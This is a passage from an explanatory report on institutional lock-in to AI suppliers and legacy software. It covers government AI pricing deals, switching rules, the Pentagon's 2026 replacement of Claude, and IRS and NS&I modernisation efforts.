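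The things the office has built around the model are harder to move to a new supplier. Its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, are easy to copy, but staff have probably adjusted them over months to correct one model's mistakes, and another model will make different ones. To find those mistakes, the office needs a test set, a collection of old cases for which it knows the right answer. It can reuse a test set it owns, but if the supplier built and kept the test set, the office has lost its main tool for judging a replacement.

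Even small differences between models can matter. If Nevada's employment agency reached its goal of 200 determinations a day and a new model drafted the opposite ruling in 2% of them, four outcomes a day would change, or around 1,000 in a working year, unless the people checking the drafts caught the differences. The agency would also have to work out which model had been right.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software, are harder to move. An agent that handles a claim may have permission to open case files, request medical evidence and write to the claimant. To replace it, the office has to set up each permission again and test what the new agent does with it. The office may not be able to move a fine-tuned model, one that a supplier has trained further on the office's own cases, because the supplier often keeps the trained model. The office can keep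 the cases and pay for new training elsewhere. If its lawyers and security staff approved a particular product for a particular use, they also have to review the replacement.

AI may also inherit older forms of lock-in. Microsoft and others are building AI assistants into programs that employees already use all day, and some of Microsoft's rivals have complained about limits on how their products can connect to its software. The CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026) gives this as a reason for investigating Microsoft's business software, starting in May 2026. A benefits office that can replace the model behind its claims system in a week might not be able to replace the assistant in its word processor as quickly.

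On the other hand, AI could do much of the work of switching. Agents that write code can rewrite connections between programs, convert old files and compare two systems' results on thousands of cases. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of changing cloud provider "at least to a degree". Engineering effort was one of the largest exit costs in the older cases. AI would help less with certification, licence terms or a supplier's refusal to hand over a trained model, because those obstacles come from rules and contracts.

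### From a dollar to a meter

AI suppliers have offered US government agencies low entry prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, negotiates common prices under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Google's price for Gemini was $0.47 per agency. At these prices, an agency had almost no financial reason to start small.

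The offers then began to expire. In September 2026 OpenAI switched to discounted usage-based pricing, which will last until the end of 2028. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, then also switched to usage-based pricing. On 27 October GSA announced a 40% discount on metered use of Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's offer was due to end on 15 November.

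Under the old offer, an agency that gave Claude to 10,000 employees paid $10,000, or $1 for each of them. With the new 40% discount, if each employee uses $20 worth a month at standard prices, the agency pays $12 a month per employee, or $1.44 million a year in total. GSA says OneGov's AI tools have saved $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. If GSA measured those savings against commercial prices, the figure also gives an idea of how much agencies' bills could rise when suppliers withdraw their discounts altogether.

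This is the pattern Farrell and Klemperer describe, and Wilkinson writes that agencies "contend with dependency on promotional pricing", but it doesn't yet show that suppliers are exploiting that dependency. A dollar would not have covered the cost of running the models, so prices would have risen even if every agency could switch immediately. Businesses have also moved to metered charges. A better test would be whether agencies with many prompts, agents and approvals built around one model end up paying more than agencies that can still switch easily. Because prices are common to the whole government, the difference may appear less in the rate than in which agencies accept the next increase.

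In one respect, the new contract's metered pricing makes it easier to return work to people a little at a time. Because there is no minimum purchase, an agency that stops using Claude for one task saves money at once, whereas under a flat fee it would have saved nothing. But metered bills are hard to predict. The research firm Gartner blames suppliers for giving too little information about how they count and charge for use, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can run up much of the cost. An agency that can't forecast its AI bill will struggle to compare it with the wages of the people who used to do the work.

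### What rules and contracts can change

Governments have mostly tried to make leaving easier by law or by contract. The European Union's Data Act, whose main provisions took effect in September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave with at most two months' notice. The supplier must help them move, normally within 30 days, and hand over their data in a usable form. From January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge customers for switching. The Act doesn't oblige a supplier to give away its trade secrets, so an office could probably recover its case files and prompts, but not necessarily a model that the supplier had fine-tuned on them.

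The law has already changed some prices. IBM told the CMA that it would charge departing EU customers only its own costs until 11 January 2027 and nothing afterwards. British customers would not get the at-cost rate, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. Britain has since negotiated something similar. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees, for at least 180 days, for British customers who decide to move at least one service. The CMA said the effect on customers' choices "remains to be seen" and planned to review progress after six months.

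Abolishing egress fees would probably have a modest effect. In the two-year example, if £10,000 of the £40,000 exit cost were an egress fee, abolishing it would lower the second year's price to £130,000. But the suppliers would then have less future profit to compete for, so the first year's price would rise to £70,000. The office would pay the same total, with a smaller price rise between the two years. It would gain more if a better rival appeared or the exit cost had grown unexpectedly. The fee is also only one of several obstacles to leaving. According to the CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees*, people who have never considered switching may know little about what would stop them, which is a reason for some caution about their views on the fee.

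The United States has relied on its power as a buyer. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, OMB told agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should let them take data and models elsewhere, require the supplier to pass on the knowledge they need, and make prices clear. The memo applies to purchases that agencies began from about October 2025, so at first it did not cover many older arrangements. A later memo, M-26-04, deals with the political neutrality of language models and adds to those contract terms. It carries out a July 2025 executive order that, unusually, makes a supplier pay for removing its model if it breaks the neutrality rules and fails to fix the problem. The order does not require the supplier to pay when an agency leaves because the system makes bad decisions.

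Good contract terms help most when an agency has another supplier it can switch to. The OneGov deals help by giving agencies terms with several AI companies. GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try different companies' models, although Will also reported that GSA has stopped offering it free. But an agency with several contracts may still rely on one supplier. Large cloud customers often use several providers and still spend most of their money with one. To keep a second supplier usable, a benefits office might send a tenth of its claims to another company's model and compare the results every month. It would pay for some duplicated work, but it would learn what switching involves before it needed to switch.

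Schrödter rejects this approach. The minister argues that neither contracts nor regulation can end dependence on proprietary software, whose owner controls the code, and that buying from a European company just replaces one dependence with another. On this view, only open source can end the dependence. Schrödter has a large project to defend, but the argument is a strong one against rules that leave the supplier in control of the code, because an institution can be left without a working system while it fights an unfair price in court.

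The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model. An office that has downloaded one can run it on its own computers for as long as it likes, and the developer can't raise the price or take the copy back. But the office needs hardware and engineers, and renting the hardware from a cloud company shifts part of its dependence to that company. Developers also often release the weights without the training data, which prevents the office from fully inspecting or rebuilding the model. A sensible compromise may be to keep an open-weight model in reserve and test it on the same cases as the commercial one. An institution that had to drop its main supplier at short notice, as the Pentagon set out to do with Claude in 2026, could then switch to it.

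These remedies make it easier to replace one AI system with another, but they don't keep caseworkers practised at deciding claims themselves. They could even weaken the case for doing so, because an office with two suppliers and a reserve model is well protected against losing any one of them, and its managers may see little point in paying for people as well. Having backups doesn't protect the office from a fault that all the models share. If every system on the market misread the same kind of medical evidence, the office could switch suppliers and still refuse the same claimants.

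## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 removing Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its systems. An institution finds out how hard it is to leave a supplier only when it leaves. The Pentagon's leaders ordered the removal and set a deadline, so its experience gives a rough idea of how long a large institution needs to change AI supplier.

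### The order and the dispute behind it

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused this demand on 26 February 2026.

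The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That put the deadline at 1 September.

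The six-month phase-out is evidence that Claude was hard to remove. Hegseth had declared Claude a danger to national security, yet the military kept using it in operations against Iran. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing services during the phase-out, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered several times to help with a handover.

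Two courts have since ruled on the designations, which rested on different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and ruled one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree. A win for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily bring Claude back, because even the California court left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI supplier.

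The appeals court also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of trying something milder, because examining every use of Claude by every major contractor would have been slow, costly and uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An institution that doesn't know where it uses a system may find it easier to ban the system outright than to pick out the risky uses. But to enforce the ban, it still has to find every place the system is used. The Pentagon had to ask its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic.

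### What had to change

Swapping out the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing programs, turned large flows of data into readable summaries, and had no connection to weapons. Staff still had to disconnect it from each program one at a time, even though this kind of use should have made it fairly easy to replace.

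Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret work had taken 18 months, so a new supplier that started in March 2026 and took as long would have finished a year after the deadline. The timetable was realistic only if Anthropic's rivals were already far along or the department could speed up its checks. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

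The workflows were harder to move. The software company Palantir's Maven platform analyzes intelligence for the military and helps it choose targets. Reuters reported in the Air Force Times that Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some developers in the department had also made their own agents to sift through data, and expected to lose them.

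Staff had to change their habits too. People who use a model for months learn which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A caseworker in the benefits office who knows that the old model misreads dates in medical letters might check every date but not notice that the new one misreads doses. This problem doesn't appear in any timetable, because the switch looks complete while staff are still missing the new model's errors.

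The department could, in principle, have kept the copy of Claude it already had. Nobody disputed in the California case that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the military's systems. The appeals court answered that the department can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic's training shapes each new version. An institution may therefore control a working copy and still depend on the supplier for improvements. The same limit applies to an open-weight model kept in reserve, which will become a worse fallback each year if the office that downloaded it doesn't update it.

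### Civilian agencies left within days

Most civilian agencies removed Claude in less than six months. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and GSA suspended it on the shared USAi platform. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block it with a firewall.

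The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better for the department to identify its dependencies and alternatives before the order came.

The most likely reason for the difference is that civilian agencies had built less around the model. An agency can block the website where its employees use a chatbot, but if its other software depends on the chatbot, blocking it breaks that software.

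The civilian agencies' move away from Claude was also easy to undo. The California court suspended the orders in March while it heard the case, and by October GSA had announced a discount on Claude for the whole government.

### Forecasts and results

Early forecasts of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely, partly because they covered different things. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate, saying that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

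Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributes the 18-month estimate to people inside the department and applies it to replacing Claude entirely. Reuters' version is more specific and probably more reliable. The estimate came from Saunders, who had helped the military adopt AI chatbots and so knew the process, but may also have had a stake in the existing tools.

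In early June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

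On these accounts, the department took about six and a half months to move most of its classified work and no more than seven and a half to finish. It missed its own 1 September deadline, with a tenth of the work still on Claude nine days later. The California court had suspended one of the two designations for most of those months, and some staff expected a settlement, so the delay isn't necessarily a sign of technical trouble.

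The move was still much quicker than 12 to 18 months. Saunders was talking about replacing one system with another, whereas Maven stayed in place and only the model inside it changed. The department also certifies its own systems, so it could give this work priority, though it hasn't said whether it did. A benefits office that has to wait for another agency's approval might not move as quickly.

The 90% figure is also hard to interpret because Michael didn't explain what it measures. If it is a share of total use, one large platform such as Maven could account for much of it, and the remaining 10% might include most of the difficult cases.

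### Smooth or painful?

Michael, the under secretary, said that the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. The people who spoke to Reuters in the spring were more critical. One IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official called the change wasteful, and others said that losing Claude Code had frustrated developers.

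All of these people had reasons to see it as they did. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified the designation, so a painful transition would have reflected badly on Michael. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar said the ability to switch models was driving the company's commercial growth. The contractors and staff had invested time in Claude and would have to replace it. Most of them spoke anonymously, which made it easier to be candid but makes their accounts harder to check.

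The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different months. In the spring, people were losing a tool they knew before its replacement was ready. By September, they had newer models and some practice with them. Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". If Maven's replacements were among the models still in testing on 8 June, the move was at most three months old, and Maven's users would have had only a summer to compare the new models with Claude.

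One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. The lack of those features would slow down any model, so the comparison isn't good evidence that the replacements are worse.

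Better evidence would come from giving Claude and its replacements the same past intelligence questions, then comparing their errors and the time analysts needed to correct them. Neither Michael nor Sankar offered such a measurement. Until somebody publishes one, it's reasonable to believe that the department completed most of the switch, but not that it lost nothing by switching.

### Orders and the people who carry them out

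Leadership ordered the department to stop using Claude, but staff differed in how hard they tried. One official told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Others were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a deal before the six months ran out.

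Contractors faced a similar choice. They could move quickly to another supplier, or unwind their use of Claude in a way that would let them return quickly if the Pentagon reversed its decision. The second option avoids paying twice for a change that might soon be undone, but it slows the exit. If enough people choose it, their unfinished work becomes a reason to cancel the order.

A firm with several suppliers had less reason to delay. Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single language model supplier, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Lockheed depends on Pentagon contracts and was unlikely to complain in public, but its explanation makes sense. Michael drew the same lesson, calling it a mistake for the department to have relied on one model, whatever one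 thought of the dispute. The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones, and people who build applications on Maven can choose among them, which should make the department's next change of model easier.

### A different model on the same platform

The official who called the change wasteful said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large sets of data, by hand in tools like Microsoft Excel. The department could therefore fall back on people and older software for at least some tasks, but this seems to have been temporary. By the autumn, both Michael and Sankar were describing a move to other companies' models, and neither mentioned any work that would stay with people.

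The removal of Claude was therefore a switch of supplier. It took the department months of work, but the military didn't have to go back to analysing data the way it had before AI. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). To withdraw Maven, the department would have to revive several of those systems or find another way to do their work.

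Returning to the old planning method would also require many more people. Sankar said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours. With 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. Sankar has an obvious interest in making the savings look large, and the comparison may leave out the time people spend checking the result. But even if the true ratio were 50 to one, a staff reduced to match the new method could not plan strikes the old way at anywhere near the same pace.

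The switch may even have made the department more dependent on Maven. Palantir's platform can run several companies' models, so replacing one is now fairly easy, which gives users another reason to put their work on the platform. A benefits office that bought a claims system offering five models could likewise end up with very little choice about the claims system, even though it could choose freely among the models.

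### When the customer doesn't choose the date

In April, while the Pentagon was looking for replacements for Claude, news reports cited by the California court said that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. OMB was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use the model too. One part of an institution can thus be leaving a supplier while another adopts that supplier's newest product, particularly if the product does something its rivals can't.

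Customers can also lose a model without deciding to leave. In June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers until about 1 July. The Pentagon had been able to keep Claude running for months while it tested other models, but a customer whose only model is suspended has to find a substitute while work piles up. If the benefits office used AI to sort 200 claims each working day and lost it for three weeks, 3,000 claims would be waiting when it returned, unless the office had another model ready or enough caseworkers to sort them by hand.

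## Old systems that cannot be switched off

If an office turns off its AI and can't do everything by hand, it needs older software to go back to. Governments have plenty of old software, but they have spent years trying to get rid of much of it. A legacy system is an old computer system that is still in use but hard to support, change or replace. Somebody chose each of these systems, often for good reasons, so their long history shows how automation becomes difficult to undo.

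### How software becomes hard to replace

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts on the Individual Master File, a system that dates from the 1960s. Every night the system takes in returns and payments, updates the accounts and produces refund data and notices, according to a 2026 IRS privacy assessment. Programmers began by turning tax rules into code, and most of the tax law that the system applies is in its core programs. Its two most complex programs contained about 200,000 lines of Assembly, a language close to the computer's own instructions, according to an IRS notice that the contracting site OrangeSlices AI reposted.

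Other systems then came to depend on the Master File's output. The privacy assessment lists more than 30 systems and agencies that exchange data with it, including the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that it interacts with hundreds of IRS applications. Each of these relies on data in a particular format, including its oddities, so a programmer who corrects an oddity may break another team's program. New laws also added systems. In The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, Faulkender, the former official, says that whenever Congress created a new programme in the tax code, the IRS built another system that didn't communicate with the existing ones. The details of one complex return can now be stored in about 18 systems.

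Written descriptions of a system tend to fall behind it. Programmers have to change the IRS's software before every filing season, and if nobody updates the description, the software becomes the only full record of the rules. The privacy assessment lists no data dictionary (a guide to what each item of data means) for the Master File, though one may exist elsewhere. According to the IRS's *Capital Investment Plan*, staff have been "harvesting" logic from parts of the old code, which suggests that they can't look it up in a written description. The plan also warns that new staff increasingly don't know the old programming languages, and that the employees who do are eligible to retire.

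The process that the computer replaced disappears. The IRS handles the accounts of about 163 million taxpayers. If a clerk could work out each account in ten minutes, the job would take about 15,000 clerks working full-time for a year, equal to a fifth of the 77,000 people who worked at the agency in May 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service*). But a system that often breaks down can keep the older process in use. England's health service had 123 critical outages in 2024, many of which sent staff back to paper.

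The Master File could have worked perfectly through all of this. Each new connection and each retirement still made it more expensive to leave.

### How many systems, and at what cost

In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between about 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that the agencies can't fix without modernising the systems.

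Agencies replace such systems slowly. GAO named ten critical systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them. They had also finished 28 of the 65 on a longer list from the same year. Of the 11 systems on the new list, only three had a complete plan, one that set milestones, described the work and settled what would happen to the old system. According to the IT company CGI, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 would make agencies list all their legacy systems and plan what to do with them.

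Federal agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on running existing systems in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure includes the cost of running newer software as well as old. The 11 systems account for less than 1% of it, and nobody knows the total for legacy systems because OMB doesn't ask agencies to report it. In British benchmarks, which are only roughly comparable, private companies in heavily regulated industries spend 67% to 70% of their technology budgets on upkeep, and the most digitally advanced companies spend about 60%. If federal agencies cut their share to 60%, they would free about $20 billion a year, though some of the gap may come from differences in what agencies and companies count as upkeep.

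Those benchmarks come from the *State of digital government review*, which Britain's technology department, DSIT, published in January 2025. The review estimates that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. The rise may mean little, because most organisations were estimating, and about 15% of those surveyed couldn't give even an estimate. Maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one. Legacy systems also take up staff time. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then have to retype the information into several old systems.

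Later British figures are no more complete. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* describes a report by the think tank Re:State, which said that nearly a quarter of the 319 central government systems officials had assessed were in the highest risk category. In May 2026 DSIT told Parliament that it couldn't use its 2024 data to rank systems for replacement, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the department's letter, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The data left out the health service, the police and local councils, and nobody had updated it. The risk scores also didn't reliably show where staff were losing the most time.

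### Working well, or impossible to leave?

A system's age is weak evidence of lock-in. One of the two tax systems on GAO's list is 59 years old, but it runs on hardware no more than a year old. The IRS reports that its computing services are available at least 99.99% of the time. An agency might reasonably keep a system that reliable for decades. GAO's list doesn't show how often agencies keep old systems because they work well, since GAO asked each agency for the three systems it most needed to modernise.

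Britain counts a product as legacy, whatever its age, if it has reached the end of its life, its supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it, or it costs too much or carries too much risk. The IRS used to count any system at least 25 years old as legacy, but in April 2025 it dropped age and technology from its definition in favour of "business outcomes and mission alignment". The change could stop staff from wasting effort on sound old software. It could also make the problem look smaller without fixing anything, since about half of the agency's 700-plus systems had met the old definition.

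A better sign of lock-in is that an institution keeps trying to leave a system and can't. The IRS has been trying to replace the Master File for many years. It abandoned its first attempt in 2009 and chartered a second programme the same year, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, by the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union. GAO's *Information Technology*, from January 2023, found that the IRS had suspended two projects essential to the replacement and no longer had a target date for finishing it, after previously aiming for 2030.

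Even that isn't pure lock-in, because the IRS suspended the projects to move staff to higher priorities. Replacing an old system may be worthwhile every year but keep being postponed for more urgent work. Half of the organisations in DSIT's survey reported that money for fixing legacy systems frequently went to something else. Britain's driver licensing agency, for example, had to divert funds to carry out new policy on electric vehicles.

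Suppose an agency pays £4 million a year to maintain an old system and would pay £1 million a year to maintain a modern one. If the replacement project costs £20 million, it pays for itself in just under seven years. But if half of such projects fail after spending their full budgets, the agency will spend an average of £40 million for each success, which takes more than 13 years to recover. The cost of exit therefore depends on the agency's in-house capacity as well as on the software, and an agency that is bad at finishing projects may be right to keep a system that a more capable agency would replace.

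### A failed replacement and a successful one

National Savings and Investments (NS&I), a British state savings bank with about 25 million customers, had outsourced much of its work to the company Atos since 1999. In 2020 it began a programme to modernise its systems and divide the work among several suppliers by March 2024. By then it had spent £111 million and none of the new services was running, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I’s transformation programme* (2026). By December 2024 the estimated total cost, including running the services, had risen from £1.7 billion to £3.0 billion. NS&I has extended Atos's contract to 2028 and may need to extend it again, perhaps to 2031.

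Britain's National Audit Office found that NS&I had a weak understanding of the system it was trying to replace. The bank awarded contracts before it knew how the system's parts depended on each other, and it planned four handovers at about the same time. After two decades of outsourcing, it also had little experience of its own. In early 2026 it still hadn't started the main work on the riskiest part, the core banking engine, which manages its accounts and runs the prize draws for its Premium Bonds.

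The IRS has done better with the two most complex programs in the Master File. In April 2016 it set up a project to rewrite them in Java, a widely used modern language. The new programs' output had to match that of the old ones, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by TIGTA, the tax agency's inspector general. Engineers ran large volumes of data through both versions and traced each difference to its source. Some differences came from faults in the new code and some from oddities in the old system. The IRS could accept others once the team had checked that they wouldn't cause problems downstream.

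The project still ran late. The team was supposed to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before it ran the two versions side by side in earnest, but it couldn't do so in time. Managers decided to start the side-by-side runs anyway and fix the remaining defects along the way. They planned for the new engine to take over in January 2025, just before the busiest months of the year. In September 2024, the IRS decided to use the old system for one more season, according to Nextgov's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024). The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The new engine has been in production since mid-2025.

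The rewrite took about nine years, or roughly 60 lines of old code a day. Any competent programmer can write that much, so most of the difficulty presumably lay in showing that the new code did the same as the old. The $70 million for a six-month delay gives some idea of the expense. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS spent $292 million on all its technology for managing tax accounts, including this project. The agency is still moving other parts of the Master File from Assembly to Java.

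The IRS changed two programs while it could still fall back on the old versions, whereas NS&I tried to change almost everything together. Two cases can't prove that this made the difference, but other large projects fit the pattern. GAO found that air traffic control modernisations take more than 12 years on average, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration hasn't always divided them into manageable pieces. The Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts to replace its health records system since 2001 and is now on its fourth. In Britain, the National Audit Office found that a group of large digital projects were more than £3 billion over their original costs and a combined 29 years behind schedule, according to TechRadar's *The UK government’s tech purchase processes “downplay” the technical risks involved*.

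### When the AI becomes the old system

An AI system can become hard to replace in the same way, and possibly sooner, because some of its rules were never written down. A programmer who knows Assembly can trace through the code why the Master File charged a penalty. But if a benefits office's AI has learned from past cases to send certain claims for review, no line of code contains that rule, and the staff may not know it exists until they replace the model and reviewers stop receiving those claims.

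The IRS's method of testing also becomes less useful when the systems are language models. A tax calculation normally has one right answer, so a computer can compare the old result with the new one. Two models that draft benefit rulings will nearly always word them differently. Software can check whether they reached the same decision, but a person still has to judge whether a missing sentence about the claimant's medical evidence matters.

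When a developer retires a model, the offices that use it face a deadline for switching. The IRS could postpone its switch because it owned the old programs and could run them for another season. An office that uses a model over the internet loses access when the developer withdraws it. Six months' notice would be shorter than the eight months the IRS set aside just to run its two versions side by side. After the withdrawal, the office can't return to the old model if the new one works poorly, or run the old one on a disputed case to see what it would have decided. The office can reduce the problem by saving the old model's answers to a large set of test cases while it still has access, or by using an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

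Forced retirement keeps the model from growing old, but the parts around it can still age. An office might carry its instructions for one model over to the next because nobody remembers which ones still matter. After ten years, it could have a new model inside an old and poorly understood system, much as the Treasury runs 59-year-old software on new hardware.

Chains of AI agents make the connections harder to trace. Suppose one agent summarises a claimant's medical evidence, a second checks the summary against the rules, and three more decide what to request, set a priority and draft a letter. The office then replaces the model behind all five, and each agent handles 2% of claims differently. If those changes are independent of one another, almost 10% of claims will have at least one. A small change in the summary may also alter every later step. People already struggle to track such connections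 in ordinary software. When the inspector general tried to find out which IRS projects depended on the new tax engine, the agency's plan didn't list any.

### When AI rewrites the old system

AI can also read, document and rewrite old code, which could make many legacy systems much cheaper to leave. In a pilot with DSIT, teams at Britain's environment department, Defra, used AI tools to complete nine months' work on old code in four weeks. Defra then carried on without DSIT's help and started its own programme for legacy applications. DSIT extended the pilot to four more organisations.

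By the department's own account, the work went nearly ten times faster than it normally would have. That figure doesn't measure whether the new code gives the same results as the old, how many faults appeared later, or whether Defra switched off any old system, which are the things that took the IRS so long.

A tenfold gain on the code also doesn't make a whole project ten times cheaper. In the earlier example, suppose half of the £20 million goes on understanding and rewriting code, and AI cuts that half from £10 million to £1 million. The project still costs £11 million, because the other £10 million goes on moving the data, retraining staff and changing connected systems. It would then pay for itself in less than four years instead of seven, or in a little over seven years instead of 13 if half of all projects still failed. That could make replacement worthwhile for an agency that had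 been right to keep its old system.

The IRS paused its modernisation work in March 2025, after spending $5.7 billion of special funding on technology, according to Brookings. By June it had cut its list of 23 programmes to nine initiatives, FedScoop reported. Its leaders wanted to rely more on AI to convert old code and aimed to finish most of the modernisation within two years. One of the old systems lets more than 60,000 employees look up and change tax accounts. The IRS plans to have AI map that system's code, convert it from COBOL, an old language, into Java, and reproduce the current screens in a web browser. Because the new version should behave exactly like the old one, the agency can reuse its existing tests and staff won't need much retraining.

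There are few results from the IRS so far. The agency has used AI tools to improve the performance of some newly converted Master File code, but its investment plan doesn't quantify the improvement. In April 2026 an IRS technology employee told Government Executive that managers were "shoving AI at us" although "they don't have the right tools for us yet". Coding tools have improved quickly, so the complaint may already be out of date. The staff shortage is harder to fix. The IRS lost 31% of its IT staff during 2025, and GAO warned that making such cuts without a plan to fill gaps in AI skills made the agency's AI projects more likely to fail.

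An exact copy also preserves whatever was wrong with the original, including rules that nobody can explain. If AI translates 200,000 lines of Assembly into Java and no employee studies the result, the agency will have code in a modern language but understand it no better than before. GAO describes several IRS tools meant to explain old code as well as rewrite it. AI can write the missing documentation, but somebody has to check its explanations against the law.

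An institution that gets rid of its old software may lose the system it would go back to if it later dropped its AI. But keeping old software is expensive. The IRS plans to replace 34 old case management systems, and by autumn 2025 it hadn't switched off any of them. In the 2024 fiscal year it spent more than $39 million on 20 of them, or about $2 million each. A benefits office that kept its old claims software in reserve would also have to pay to maintain it, and would have to enter every change in benefit law in both systems. If it updated only the new system, the old one would soon be calculating payments under outdated rules.

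AI could make such a reserve much cheaper by writing each update for both systems and testing that the old software still gives lawful answers. The office might even stop running the old software and keep only its code, its test cases and an up-to-date statement of the rules, which AI could use to rebuild a working system when needed. Rebuilding would take longer than switching on a reserve system, and it would work only if the office had kept the rules somewhere other than in the model it wanted to stop using.

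## Whether people keep skills they no longer practise

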